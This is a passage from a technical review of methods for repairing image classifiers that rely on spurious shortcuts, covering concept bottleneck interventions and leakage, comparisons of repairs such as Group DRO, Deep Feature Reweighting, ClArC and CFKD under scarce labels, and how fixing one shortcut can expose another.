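Suppose a model predicts the same value θ for every image, with loss ½(θ − c)² on each. If 3 of 10 images have the concept label 1, training gives θ = 0.3. Changing one of those labels to 0 changes that image's gradient from −0.7 to 0.3, a difference of 1. Since H is 10, the new value is 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2, exactly what retraining would give. For a neural network, the formula is only an approximation.

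The method can also delete a concept by fixing its output at zero and adjusting the remaining parameters. This approximates the result of ordinary retraining, so a model trained on biased data could relearn the same shortcut through other concepts, as happened with "beach" and "water".

### Copying the repair into an ordinary network

A team may want to keep using an ordinary network while correcting it through concepts. CBM-HNMU, which Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Intervening in Black Box*, edits a bottleneck model that imitates the network, then trains the network to imitate the edited version:

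1. Find the classes that the network most often confuses with each other on validation images.
2. Train a bottleneck model to reproduce the network's outputs for those classes, using phrases written by a language model as concepts.
3. Find the concepts that most often lower the score of the true class or raise the score of a wrong one, and set their weights for the affected class to zero.
4. Train the original network to match the edited bottleneck on the confused classes and its own earlier outputs on all the others.

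If the original network assigns a total probability of 0.3 to the other classes, 0.7 remains for the two confused classes. If the edited bottleneck splits its own probability for those two classes 80 to 20, their targets become 0.56 and 0.14.

The method improved accuracy in every reported combination of network and dataset, but the gains were small. The largest was 2.64 percentage points, from 80.92% to 83.56% on CIFAR-10, and the smallest was 0.17. The average gain for each network was about one point. Editing all the classes at once gave much worse results than editing fewer than a quarter of them, probably because one small bottleneck cannot imitate the whole network well.

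Some of the improvement does not depend on finding the right concepts. In six comparisons, removing random concepts still gave about two fifths of the total gain, which suggests that the extra training itself helped. Xiong and colleagues report overall accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, so their results don't show whether the method fixes poor performance on a subgroup.

### Missing concepts and leaked information

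Corrections cannot supply information that the list of concepts leaves out. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with the robots' feet. Whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat mattered for its type, but the concept list named only the six foot shapes in the training data. For the 40% of test robots that had one of four other shapes, the correct value of every foot concept was "absent", so the model had no way to represent their feet.

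Even after the researchers corrected every concept, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With "pointy or flat" on the list, the figures were 91% and 93%. With the incomplete list, the fully corrected model was also about two points less accurate than an ordinary network, which scored 88%.

Some bottleneck models let information from the image bypass the listed concepts. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept with a vector that can also carry other information. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three such designs, and none outperformed the ordinary network with the incomplete list, even after perfect corrections. The embedding model encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar feet could not use reliably.

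Information can also get through an ordinary bottleneck because concept scores are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model scores "webbed feet" at 0.7 for gulls and 0.9 for ducks. Both birds have webbed feet, but the label predictor can use the difference in scores to tell them apart. This is called leakage. It can make a model more accurate until someone intervenes, because correcting both scores to 1 removes the difference.

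On the robots, leakage was severe when CLIP had labelled the concepts. Correcting all the uncertain concepts with the dataset's own labels lowered the bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. The researchers then rounded each concept score to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding did not change which concepts the model predicted to be present. Anyone with a bottleneck model can run this rounding test before relying on interventions, and it needs no new concept labels.

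### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that interventions can fail when conditions change if the model lets information bypass its concepts. They added noise to bird photographs and corrected every concept. A concept embedding model was still much less accurate on the noisy photographs than on clean ones, while an ordinary bottleneck was equally accurate on both. This failure matters because interventions should be especially useful when conditions change, for example when a scan is noisy but a radiologist can still read it.

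In the ordinary bottleneck, correcting every concept replaces the label predictor's entire input, so noise in the image no longer affects the label. In the embedding model, the corrected vectors still contain information from the noisy image, a problem called leakage poisoning. This information makes up for missing concepts on familiar images, but it can spoil corrections on unfamiliar ones.

Their alternative, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when a concept prediction is uncertain. For each state of a concept, present or absent, it uses the vector

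v + (1 − H(p)) · r(x)

where v is the same for every image, r(x) comes from the particular image, and H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probability p. Entropy is 1 at p = 0.5, which removes r(x) completely. At p = 0.9 it is 0.47, which leaves 53% of r(x), and at p = 0.99 about 92% remains.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM was more accurate than strong alternatives on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without interventions. But its protection against misleading information depends on the model becoming less certain when inputs change, so a confidently wrong model would keep most of it.

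### When a correct value makes the label worse

Even without leakage, correcting one concept can make the label wrong if its error had been cancelling out another. Suppose a class score is 3c₁ − 2c₂ − 0.5, both concepts are present, and a positive score gives the right label. The model predicts 0.4 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.5. Correcting only the second concept lowers the score to −1.3, which makes the label wrong. Correcting the first as well brings the score back to 0.5.

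Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as the resulting change in average loss:

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

R_S is the average loss after correcting the concepts in S, and R_∅ is the average loss with no corrections. If R_S is greater than R_∅, the corrections made predictions worse. Partial corrections matter most in practice, since few people will check every concept.

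Espinosa Zarlenga had argued that leakage is harmless under two conditions. The model must keep the label information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in that concept's own representation. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that these conditions are not enough. They constructed cases that meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as desired, yet correcting the concept increases the loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof shows that such harm is possible, not how common it is.

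Training a model to do well when every concept has been corrected does not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. The researchers therefore add a penalty for any intermediate correction that increases the loss. They report that using both greatly reduces harm and keeps accuracy about the same.

### Auditing the corrections

Lower harm sounds like an improvement, but a model can also achieve it by ignoring corrections. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, separate the two possibilities by splitting the effect of corrections into harm and useful gain. If Δℓ is the change in loss caused by one correction, then

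harm = average of max(Δℓ, 0), useful gain = average of max(−Δℓ, 0)

loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Suppose four corrections change a model's loss by +0.4, +0.2, −0.6 and −0.8. Averaged over the four, harm is 0.15 and useful gain is 0.35, so the loss falls by 0.20. If a second model's loss changes by only a quarter as much each time, its harm is much lower, at about 0.04, but its average loss falls by only 0.05, so from the same starting loss it ends up with worse predictions.

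A high loss before correction can also make harm look low. If a correction raises one model's loss from 0.40 to 0.45 and leaves another's at 0.50, only the first model shows harm, but its corrected prediction is still better.

#### Breast ultrasound

The audit used three collections of breast ultrasound images. Experts had labelled six features of each lesion, such as its shape and margin, and the models predicted whether it was benign or malignant. Lai and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to accept corrections. One minimises the average loss over the possible sets of corrections to an image, and the other minimises the worst loss. They used both methods to train models on each collection, each pair and all three together, then tested every model on each collection, which gave 21 comparisons between the methods.

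Both models started from the same uncorrected prediction, that of the average-loss model, so that only their responses to corrections were compared. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced useful gain by more than it reduced harm, so the loss after correction was higher. The table shows the three cases in which training and test images came from the same collection. Differences are in nats, the unit of loss for natural logarithms.

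| Collection | Harm removed | Useful gain lost | Increase in loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private hospital images** | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.0092 |
| **BUSI** | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.0188 |
| **BUS-BRA** | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.0340 |

An increase of 0.034 nats lowers the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right diagnosis by about 3%. Choosing between the two models by harm alone also meant choosing the one that, after two corrections per case, turned fewer wrong diagnoses into right ones, by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points of all cases.

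The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 independent studies. The models were also poor at predicting the concepts, and worst-case training did more harm than good only where those predictions were poor. On a separate set of 146 cases, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The starting point can also matter, since one comparison on BUS-BRA reversed when both models started from the worst-case model's prediction and the researchers had adjusted the size of the responses.

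#### The penalty on harmful corrections

Lai and colleagues also tested the penalty of Verghese and colleagues on CUB, with 80 different sets of concepts. As in the original study, the penalty reduced harm from partial corrections in all 80 and barely changed accuracy. But it also raised the loss in all 80, whether the researchers corrected none, some or all of the concepts. After they adjusted the models' confidence on validation data, the loss was about 0.005 nats higher with the penalty, even before any correction. The penalty therefore reduced harm mostly by making the models worse before correction.

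A second experiment held the starting predictions fixed, so the penalty could change only how the model responded to corrections. Correcting a single concept did 8.5% as much harm in the penalised model as in the unpenalised one, but it also produced only 9.3% as much gain. Shrinking an unpenalised model's responses gave nearly the same average results when the two models were matched for harm on the data used for fitting.

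An increase of 0.005 nats is small, and a hospital might accept it to avoid corrections that make predictions worse. Penalties at 1% and 3% of the original strength achieved 10% and 28% of the original reduction in harm without raising the loss after partial corrections.

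## Choosing a repair when labelled examples are scarce

A team that has traced a failure to a concept can choose among many repairs, but published results rarely show which one suits its case. Most results come from the developers of one of the methods and use benchmarks where the failing group has at least dozens of labelled examples, whereas a hospital might have only ten X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs.

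Delzer and Bender recreated this kind of scarcity in their April 2026 comparison of five repairs: Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which adds edited images; Group DRO; Deep Feature Reweighting; and two versions of ClArC, the projection and the gradient penalty.

### Eight images for training, two for validation

The comparison used five sets of images, each with two classes and one spurious feature:

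- **Squares** are computer-generated images. The task is to tell whether a small red square is dark or bright, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling** uses CelebA faces with a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces.
- **Blond** also uses CelebA. The task is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender.
- **Camelyon17** contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The images come from two hospitals and differ in colour.
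- **Follicles** contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at an early or later stage of growth. The spurious feature is their size.

For each of the first four, Delzer and Bender drew 800 training images and 200 validation images, in two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of each class's images, which leaves two groups with only 8 training images and 2 validation images each. In the asymmetric version, one class has the 98:2 split and the other is evenly divided, so only one group is that small. Follicles had too few images to resample, so Delzer and Bender left it unchanged, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

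The validation images are as skewed as the training images. On symmetric Squares, the unrepaired network scored 97.5% on the validation images but 1.8% on the worst group of a balanced test set.

All five methods started from the same trained network, so Group DRO had to repair a finished model instead of training a new one. For the four methods that need group labels, the researchers kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images, which is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the four groups.

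Both researchers have co-written papers on CFKD, and some of their choices may have favoured it. They used a network trained on balanced data, instead of a person, to judge the edited images. They gave Deep Feature Reweighting no new images because they thought extra data would give it an unfair advantage. On most datasets it had to reuse 32 training images, and the network being repaired usually already classified all of them correctly. However, the researchers searched many settings for the two ClArC methods and mostly kept the defaults for CFKD.

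### Results with true group labels

Each cell gives the average group accuracy on test images, then the worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | No repair | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | Projection | Gradient penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Squares, symmetric** | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| **Squares, asymmetric** | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
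| **Smiling, symmetric** | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| **Smiling, asymmetric** | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| **Blond, symmetric** | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| **Blond, asymmetric** | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
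| **Camelyon17, symmetric** | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| **Camelyon17, asymmetric** | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| **Follicles** | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine rows. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four rows and the gradient penalty came first in three. Averaged over all nine rows, worst-group accuracy was 63% for CFKD and 61% for the gradient penalty, compared with 48% for both Group DRO and the projection, 36% for Deep Feature Reweighting and 22% without a repair.

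Each method had its own weaknesses:

- **Deep Feature Reweighting** barely changed the network on symmetric Squares, because the 32 images left almost no loss to reduce. The method did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially got only 81.6% of them right.
- **Group DRO** lowered worst-group accuracy on symmetric Smiling. On symmetric Squares, its gains on the small groups came with some new errors on the large ones.
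- **The projection** was the only method that improved both measures in every row, but on symmetric Blond it gained less than one point on the worst group. The researchers also fine-tuned the later layers after adding it, which took a minute or two.
- **The gradient penalty** did not help average accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17. Small changes in its settings could change the results drastically, and good settings for one dataset often failed on another.
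- **CFKD** made the worst group worse on asymmetric Camelyon17. The edited images looked plausible, but without expert knowledge of tissue the researchers could not tell what had gone wrong. It was also the most expensive method, since it needs an image generator.

### Results with inferred group labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heatmaps of what the network relied on. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. Someone who did not already know the spurious feature would probably have found this much harder.

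Even so, they got no usable labels for four of the nine datasets: both versions of Blond, asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17. The maps of Blond often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. On symmetric Camelyon17, a black bar in a few images distracted from the difference in colour. On symmetric Smiling, the analysis put 30 images in one of the small groups, and only 20% of them belonged there.

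For the remaining five datasets, the table gives average group accuracy with true labels, then with inferred ones. CFKD is missing because it does not use group labels.

| Dataset | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | Projection | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Squares, symmetric** | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| **Squares, asymmetric** | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
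| **Smiling, symmetric** | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| **Camelyon17, asymmetric** | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| **Follicles** | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

Using inferred labels lowered each method's results by about 1 to 4 points on average, but some individual results changed much more. On Follicles, the gradient penalty left the network less accurate than it had been before the repair.

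The Squares results are the most revealing because the inferred labels were almost perfect, with only 3 of the 1,000 wrong in the symmetric version and 7 in the asymmetric one. Yet the gradient penalty gained 7.2 points on symmetric Squares, and the projection lost 9.0 on asymmetric Squares. If nearly identical labels can lead to such different results, gaps of several points between methods in the first table may be noise too.

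### Why two validation images are not enough

Much of this noise probably comes from choosing the settings. With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the true accuracy is p, these results have probabilities (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p²:

| True accuracy | Measured 0% | Measured 50% | Measured 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| **80%** | 4% | 32% | 64% |

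Suppose a team tries 51 settings, of which one gives an accuracy of 80% on the small group and the other fifty give 30%. Between four and five of the poor settings will get both images right by luck. If the team picks the highest score and breaks ties at random, it will choose the good setting about 14% of the time. A blind guess would be right 2% of the time. With 20 validation images from the group, the figure would be about 99%. (These calculations treat the results of different settings as independent. In practice every setting faces the same two images, so one odd image can mislead the whole search.)

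Average group accuracy does not solve the problem because, in the symmetric datasets, one image from a small group changes it by 12.5 points, while one from a large group changes it by about 0.26 points.

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, validation scores did not always identify the settings that worked best on the test images. On asymmetric Blond, the projection worked best after the first layer on the validation images but after the sixth on the test images. On Follicles, the selected projection used a filter and reached 76.6%, while the same settings with a pattern vector would have reached 81.1%. For the gradient penalty with inferred labels on Follicles, validation scores did not predict test scores among the 20 highest-ranked versions.

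Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting have few settings to tune, so there is less risk of picking one that scored well by chance. A team with so little data should therefore try only a few settings, chosen in advance. It could also use cross-validation, which uses each of the ten labelled images for validation in turn. This gives ten results per setting instead of two, but requires running each repair several times.

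### Choosing settings without group labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, had earlier measured what different selection rules cost. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 methods and 12 datasets of images and text, and they trained more than 10,000 models. They used each rule to decide when to stop training, then compared the result with the best stopping point for the worst group. These are the average losses on six datasets:

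| Stop when this is highest on validation data | Worst-group accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| **Accuracy on the worst class** | 1.8 points |
| **Average of the class accuracies** | 2.7 points |
| **Overall AUC** | 8.4 points |
| **Overall accuracy** | 15.0 points |

Worst-class accuracy is a good default because it needs only class labels. But it works only if the failing group is large enough to lower the accuracy of its class. On the symmetric datasets above, a network that used only the spurious feature would still score 98% on both classes.

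*ShakyPrepend* (2026) suggests that when data are limited, tuning for overall loss is often safer than tuning for the worst group's loss. In its simulations, tuning for the worst group's loss worked well with 26,000 training points but was unreliable with 260. This advice is risky when a shortcut is strong. Overall loss varies less from sample to sample, but it can consistently favour the model that uses the shortcut, as overall accuracy seems to have done in SubpopBench.

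With many groups, one compromise is to tune on the average accuracy of the few worst groups. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) report in *Stylized Meta-Album* that this gave better worst-group accuracy on test data than tuning on the single worst group. It would help little when there are four groups and one or two of them have only two images.

Published scores can also overstate what a team without group labels will achieve. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels. This makes the comparison consistent, but a team without group labels could not select a version this way.

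### Benchmarks disagree on the best repair

SubpopBench's hardest setting provides no group labels for training or validation, so methods such as Group DRO treat each class as a group. Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 64.5% for Group DRO and 66.2% for Deep Feature Reweighting. Two other methods that retrain only the classifier on top of the network scored 66.1% and 65.4%.

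These averages combine very different results for different kinds of failure. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced the classifier's training, worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with very unequal classes. It did not improve where an attribute was rare but present in the training data, and it fell slightly where the attribute was missing. Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower precision on their worst class, so they raised more false alarms.

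Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, analysed these results further. Deep Feature Reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. To find out which benchmarks to trust, they proposed three tests:

1. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
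2. Different methods should get different scores.
3. The benchmark should agree most with benchmarks where the spurious feature causes a similar amount of difficulty.

The third test needs a measure of that difficulty. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with more weight on small groups, and compare how well each predicts the worst group's labels in the test set:

K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ordinary model) ]

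K is 0 if reweighting makes no difference. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, so the spurious feature is probably not the main difficulty in NICO++. A benchmark of ImageNet objects on altered backgrounds failed all three tests, and MultiNLI failed the third.

Bell and colleagues advise computing K for one's own data and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their test, this was the best of three strategies on five of eight datasets, counting one tie. But according to their figures, it beat always using Group DRO by only about 0.35 points on average, whereas always sampling the groups equally beat Group DRO by about 0.8. Computing K also requires group labels, and an estimate from a handful of images would be as noisy as the validation scores above.

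More recent work also gives reason to distrust a single ranking. Mussard and colleagues combined photographs with artistic styles to create datasets with up to 12 classes and 12 styles, in which each class usually appears in one style. The ranking of seven methods changed with the number of groups and how rare the small groups were. Discarding images until all groups were the same size remained competitive. With 12 classes and 12 styles, no method that trained without group labels clearly beat ordinary training on any of eight datasets.

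### The value of fresh images

A later experiment helps explain why Deep Feature Reweighting did so badly with eight images per group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, refitted the last layer of the same network on balanced groups, taken either from its training images or from held-out images. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Smallest training group | Refit on training images | Refit on held-out images |
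|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 56 | 73.8% | 92.5% |
| **CelebA** | 1,387 | 87.6% | 89.4% |

Reusing training images lowered performance by 19 points on Waterbirds but only 2 on CelebA. Part of the Waterbirds gap may be because the held-out set had a larger share of mismatched birds. Still, it makes sense to set aside some images of a rare group before training, if there are enough to spare.

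The refit also mattered more than the training before it. Wang and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds in four different ways, and applying the same last-layer refit to each reduced the gap in their worst-group accuracies from 12.2 points to 1.25. Any more elaborate repair should therefore have to beat a plain refit on the same images.

Comparisons now often sort methods by the labels they need, as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) does with its eight baselines. In the published scores that Wang and colleagues collected for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, ordinary training averaged 59.1% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO averaged 83.4% when every training example had a group label, and 83.1% when a method called XRM inferred the groups. Inferred groups can therefore work nearly as well as true ones, at least on these benchmarks, which have far more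 examples than a team with ten X-rays would have.

### Matching the repair to the situation

If possible, collecting more images of the failing subgroup is usually the best first step, since they help with both the repair and the choice of settings. Otherwise, the choice of repair depends mainly on the available labels, access to the model, the budget and whether other classes legitimately need the concept. The table suggests which repair to try first, though another may work better.

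| Labels available | Access to the model | Retraining budget | Do other classes need the concept? | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups for all training images, with dozens in the smallest** | All weights | Full training | Yes or no | Equal sampling of groups, then Group DRO |
| **Groups for a held-out set, with dozens in the smallest** | Last layer | Minutes | Yes or no, if the set covers those classes | Deep Feature Reweighting |
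| **A few images with and without the concept** | Inner layers | None or minutes | No | Projection, with brief fine-tuning if possible |
| **A few images with and without the concept** | Inner layers | None | Yes | Reactive projection, only for the affected class |
| **A few images with and without the concept** | Inner layers | Hours, including a search for settings | Yes | Gradient penalty on the affected class |
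| **Classes only, with an expert to judge edited images** | All weights | High, including an image generator | Yes or no | CFKD |
| **Classes only** | Last layer | Minutes | No | Refit balanced by class, or ShortcutProbe |
| **Named concepts in a bottleneck model** | Concept weights | None | Yes or no | Pruning the concept for the affected class |
| **Subgroup known for each new input** | Scores only | None | Yes or no | A separate decision threshold, or human review |

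## Testing whether a repair helps beyond its target

Any repair, not only a misdirected projection, can add errors outside the subgroup it was meant for. A team should therefore compare the original and repaired models in four places:

1. **New examples of the targeted subgroup**, which the team did not use to find the subgroup, repair the model or choose the settings.
2. **Subgroups that share a concept with the target**, where the repair might also help.
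3. **Unrelated subgroups**, which share none of the concepts that define the target.
4. **Data from a new source**, such as another hospital with different scanners and patients.

Suppose a hospital repairs a collapsed-lung detector that misses untreated patients, who have no chest drain. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Test images | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
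| **Target: collapse, no drain** | 100 | 70% | 88% |
| **Shares the collapse: collapse, drain** | 100 | 97% | 98% |
| **Shares the missing drain: no collapse, no drain** | 700 | 95% | 88% |
| **Shares neither: no collapse, drain** | 100 | 60% | 58% |
| **New hospital: collapse, no drain** | 100 | 65% | 68% |

The repaired detector catches 18 more untreated collapses, but it also raises 49 more false alarms on patients with neither a collapse nor a drain. Worst-group accuracy at the first hospital falls only from 60% to 58%, so it would hardly show this change. The hospital might still accept the trade, because an untreated collapse can kill and a false alarm usually just leads to a second look. At the new hospital, the gain is only three images, which could be due to chance.

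The detector improved on both groups with a collapse and got worse on both groups without one, so the repair may only have made it more likely to predict a collapse. To check this, the hospital can lower the original detector's threshold until it also catches 88% of the untreated collapses. If false alarms rise by about as much as they did after the repair, the repair did no more than lowering the threshold would.

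### When fixing one slice helps related ones

A repair should help related subgroups if the same weakness causes their errors. Chen and colleagues tested this with a network that classifies pictures of bears, including teddy bears. They chose one error slice HiBug2 had found, sitting white teddy bears, and took 20 matching images from held-out data. They fine-tuned the network on these for 20 epochs (passes through the data), then measured its accuracy on the validation images.

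| Validation images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Match the slice** | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| **In slices that share a tag with it** | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| **In slices that share no tag with it** | 82.9% | 79.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that error slices are not separate bugs. For example, if the network had trouble with white fur, training on sitting white teddy bears could also help with standing ones. They attribute the worse performance on the other slices to overfitting to the 20 training images.

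One slice and 20 training images are too few to support a general conclusion. Chen and colleagues also don't give the number of validation images in each row. The percentages in the first row are consistent with 16 images, with 8 classified correctly before the repair and 14 after. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy after the repair would be about 62% to 98%. The gain on the target slice is large enough to be believable, but the 2.2-point gain on related slices may be noise.

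Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning taught the network to answer "teddy bear" more often, since all 20 images had that label. This would improve accuracy on teddy bears of every kind but reduce it on real bears, especially polar bears, which the network already confused with white teddy bears. Counting the polar bears it labels "teddy bear" before and after the repair would test this. Fine-tuning on 20 random teddy bear images would show how much the choice of slice mattered.

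A larger experiment by the same team gives better evidence that targeted images help overall. Adding about 500 images from the worst slices raised the network's test accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, averaged over five runs, while adding the same number of random images raised it to 81.7%. But overall accuracy doesn't show which other slices gained or lost.

### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

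Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing one spurious feature's influence often widened the accuracy gap linked to another. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a classifier must distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car on an urban or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it.

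In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both therefore mismatch the car in only 0.25% of the images, or 20 out of 8,000. The test set has equal numbers of every combination, but it is small, with 500 images according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*.

Li and colleagues report how far accuracy drops in each unusual group. The table gives these drops as accuracies. The average weights the groups by how common they are in the training data.

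| Training method | Average | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| **Group DRO, background labels only** | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| **Group DRO, object labels only** | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| **Group DRO, both labels** | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| **Last Layer Ensemble** | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

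With background labels, Group DRO raised accuracy by 9.5 points on cars with an unusual background but lowered it by 17.3 points on cars with an unusual object. With object labels, accuracy fell on the first group and rose on the second. Each group has about 125 test images, so the 17.3-point loss is about 22 images and unlikely to be noise. Accuracy on cars where both the background and the object were unusual rose with either set of labels, so a team that checked only this hardest group would have missed the losses.

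The background also kept much of its influence on the network. In the second row, accuracy differs by 30 points between the last two columns, whose pictures differ only in background. If the network had stopped using the background, the two accuracies would be about the same.

Labels for both features helped much more, although accuracy on cars with only an unusual background was still slightly lower than after ordinary training. The gap Li and colleagues report for this group shrank from 15.3 to 10.9 points, but only because average accuracy fell by 6 points. A team should therefore look at accuracies as well as gaps.

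#### Methods that guess the groups

Just Train Twice infers the groups from an early network's mistakes. On UrbanCars, the result depended on when the first stage of training stopped. After one epoch, the ordinary network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of images and with the object in 60.6%. Its mistakes were therefore mostly cars on unusual backgrounds, and giving these more weight improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds but reduced it on unusual objects. After two epochs, the predictions agreed with each in about 71% of images. Using that network's mistakes improved accuracy on unusual objects but lowered it on unusual backgrounds from 82.3% to 71.3%.

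#### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had added on purpose. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

They then retrained the last layer of such a network on pictures with altered textures, to make it less dependent on texture. The accuracy lost to the watermark rose from 25.4 to 25.9 points. Several of the other ImageNet changes they count as increases are similarly small, so the UrbanCars results are stronger evidence.

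### Lost support and substitute shortcuts

It is tempting to conclude that a network whose accuracy falls on unusual objects must rely on objects more than before. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that this doesn't follow. The analysis uses a simple linear model in which each feature adds its strength to the score of the correct class if it agrees with the label, and subtracts it otherwise. In symbols, the margin is

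M = s_core + Σ s_agree − Σ s_disagree

where s_core is the strength of the relevant feature and the sums cover the spurious features that the model still uses. The prediction is correct if M is above zero.

Suppose a car's body has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5 (invented numbers). To remove a feature's influence, a team trains on edited images in which that feature varies at random. The margins are then:

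| Test images | No edits | Background edited in training | Both edited in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both usual** | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| **Unusual background** | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| **Unusual object** | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| **Both unusual** | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Editing only the background makes the model fail on cars with an unusual object, even though the object's strength is still 2.5. The usual background had been outweighing the misleading object, and the repair removed that support for the correct answer.

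The lowest margin still rises from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as the edits cover more spurious features, although accuracy on individual groups can. A team can stop editing once the relevant feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined, which in this example requires editing both shortcuts.

A repair may instead make a network rely more on a substitute shortcut. Suppose a chest drain and a text marker appear in exactly the same X-rays, and a network gives each a weight of 1.5. If a repair removes the drain's influence, retraining may raise the marker's weight to 3. Alavi's model excludes this case because it assumes that spurious features are independent of each other within each class, which real ones often aren't. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) warns that models may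 use several redundant shortcuts and can shift to another when a repair weakens one. The same could happen after concept ablation fine-tuning.

Swapping the object in the same pictures before and after the repair distinguishes lost support from a substitute. The swap changes the class score by as much as before if the explanation is lost support, and by more if it is a substitute. Because retraining can stretch or shrink all the scores, the change should be measured relative to the effect of swapping the car itself.

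#### Tests with two, four and eight shortcuts

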